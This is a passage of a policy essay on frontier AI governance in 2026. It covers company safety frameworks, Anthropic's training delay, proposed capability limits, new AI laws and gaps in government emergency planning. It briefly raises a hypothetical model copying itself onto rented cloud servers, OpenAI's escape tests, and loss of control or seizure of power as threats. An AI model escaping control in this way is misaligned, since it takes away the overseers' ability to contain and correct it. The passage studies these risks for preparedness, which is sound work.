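OpenAI has made some of the changes permanent. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

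On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had called for a slower pace. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a competitor.

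Nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it delayed a model without citing a threshold or an accident. This counts against the view that a company will slow down only when a rule or a scandal forces it to. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Competitors and governments can't plan around a delay that depends on one company's judgement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which weakens the assumption that investors will always punish a delay, though it doesn't prove that they liked this one.

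Anthropic may soon face a test of version 3.0. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The policy's threshold for AI research is also a doubling of the pace of progress, but relative to 2018–2024 and across AI capabilities as a whole. METR's estimate therefore doesn't show that a model has crossed the threshold, but it makes the question more urgent.

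Amodei also wants a law to replace voluntary promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that how dangerous AI is depends on how people build and govern it. His proposals include government powers to block training or release, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. He gives no values for the capability thresholds. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, and that by racing to set an example it encourages others to race too.

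Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which the industry could raise as safety methods improve. They suggested basing these partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the limit. Altman and Brockman also did not specify who would enforce the limits.

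### Did the early plans help?

On a favourable reading, the early plans gave companies definitions, tests and safeguards that they could use when they needed them. OpenAI did not have to start arguing in August about what counted as a critical cyber capability, because it had defined the term in April 2025. Anthropic had classifiers ready when it could no longer rule out that its models would help someone make a weapon.

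On the unfavourable reading, the companies kept only the promises that weren't too burdensome and changed the rest. Anthropic kept ASL-3, which it says it could meet without an unreasonable burden. It expected the higher levels to be far harder to meet alone, and it dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't meet them. OpenAI's Critical rule has been tested less severely, because less than a month passed between the first warning about Astra and its release.

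Most of the evidence fits both readings, because plans to prepare safeguards have fared well and promises to stop have fared poorly. Even the success with safeguards may owe something to lucky timing. OpenAI was already strengthening its systems after a public embarrassment when the Astra results arrived, and nobody can tell how strictly it would have applied the rule otherwise. A harder test would be a threshold that required a company to stop for many months while a competitor was about to overtake it, and neither company has yet stopped under those conditions.

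### Laws and the White House accord

A law can make it harder for a company to quietly abandon its plan. Anthropic says voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped shape the first such laws.

| Measure | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025; the European Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
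| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor, both voluntary | Signed in September 2026 |

The EU has the strongest powers of the four. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, impose fines and, if necessary, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The American laws mainly require companies to disclose what they plan to do and what has gone wrong. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and justify it. This would expose a retreat like Anthropic's in February, although Anthropic published and explained that one anyway.

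Illinois has chosen a law on audits instead. Before any harm occurs, an auditor can check whether a company followed its plan, whereas an incident report comes afterwards. The White House accord also calls for auditors, but no court can enforce it, so a company that found an audit inconvenient could leave the accord more easily than it could ignore a law.

### Government emergency plans

An incident report is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the new reporting laws assume a government can work out what caused an incident, contain it and repair the damage. They ask what would happen if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented cloud servers today. Somebody would have to detect it, one agency would have to take charge, and that agency would need the legal power to make the cloud company shut down the servers.

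Existing plans rarely answer these questions. The United Kingdom's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials judge less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also requires a probability for each risk. The British risk register treats AI as a long-running pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. In the United States, RAND, a research organisation, published an outline for a loss-of-control response plan in October 2025, but the outline gives no agency any authority.

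Mengesha and colleagues examined 13 capabilities and, in preliminary ratings, judged that a competent government could improvise only one of them in time. They expect biological and cyber emergencies to be easier to handle, because health agencies and computer security teams already exist. Fewer institutions are in place to respond to a loss of control or a seizure of power.

In 2026 the British government assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a red team challenge the results. These capabilities are general, however, and no department is responsible for working out what more an AI emergency would require. RAND's crisis exercises have explored how officials might respond to AI, but they didn't rehearse a plan that names who gives the orders. OpenAI's escape tests in September came closer to a real drill, although they covered only the company's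 own systems.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend reviewing any set of emergency scenarios when agreed warning signs appear. American planners wrote a national set in the mid-2000s and left it unchanged, and it still shaped the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed.
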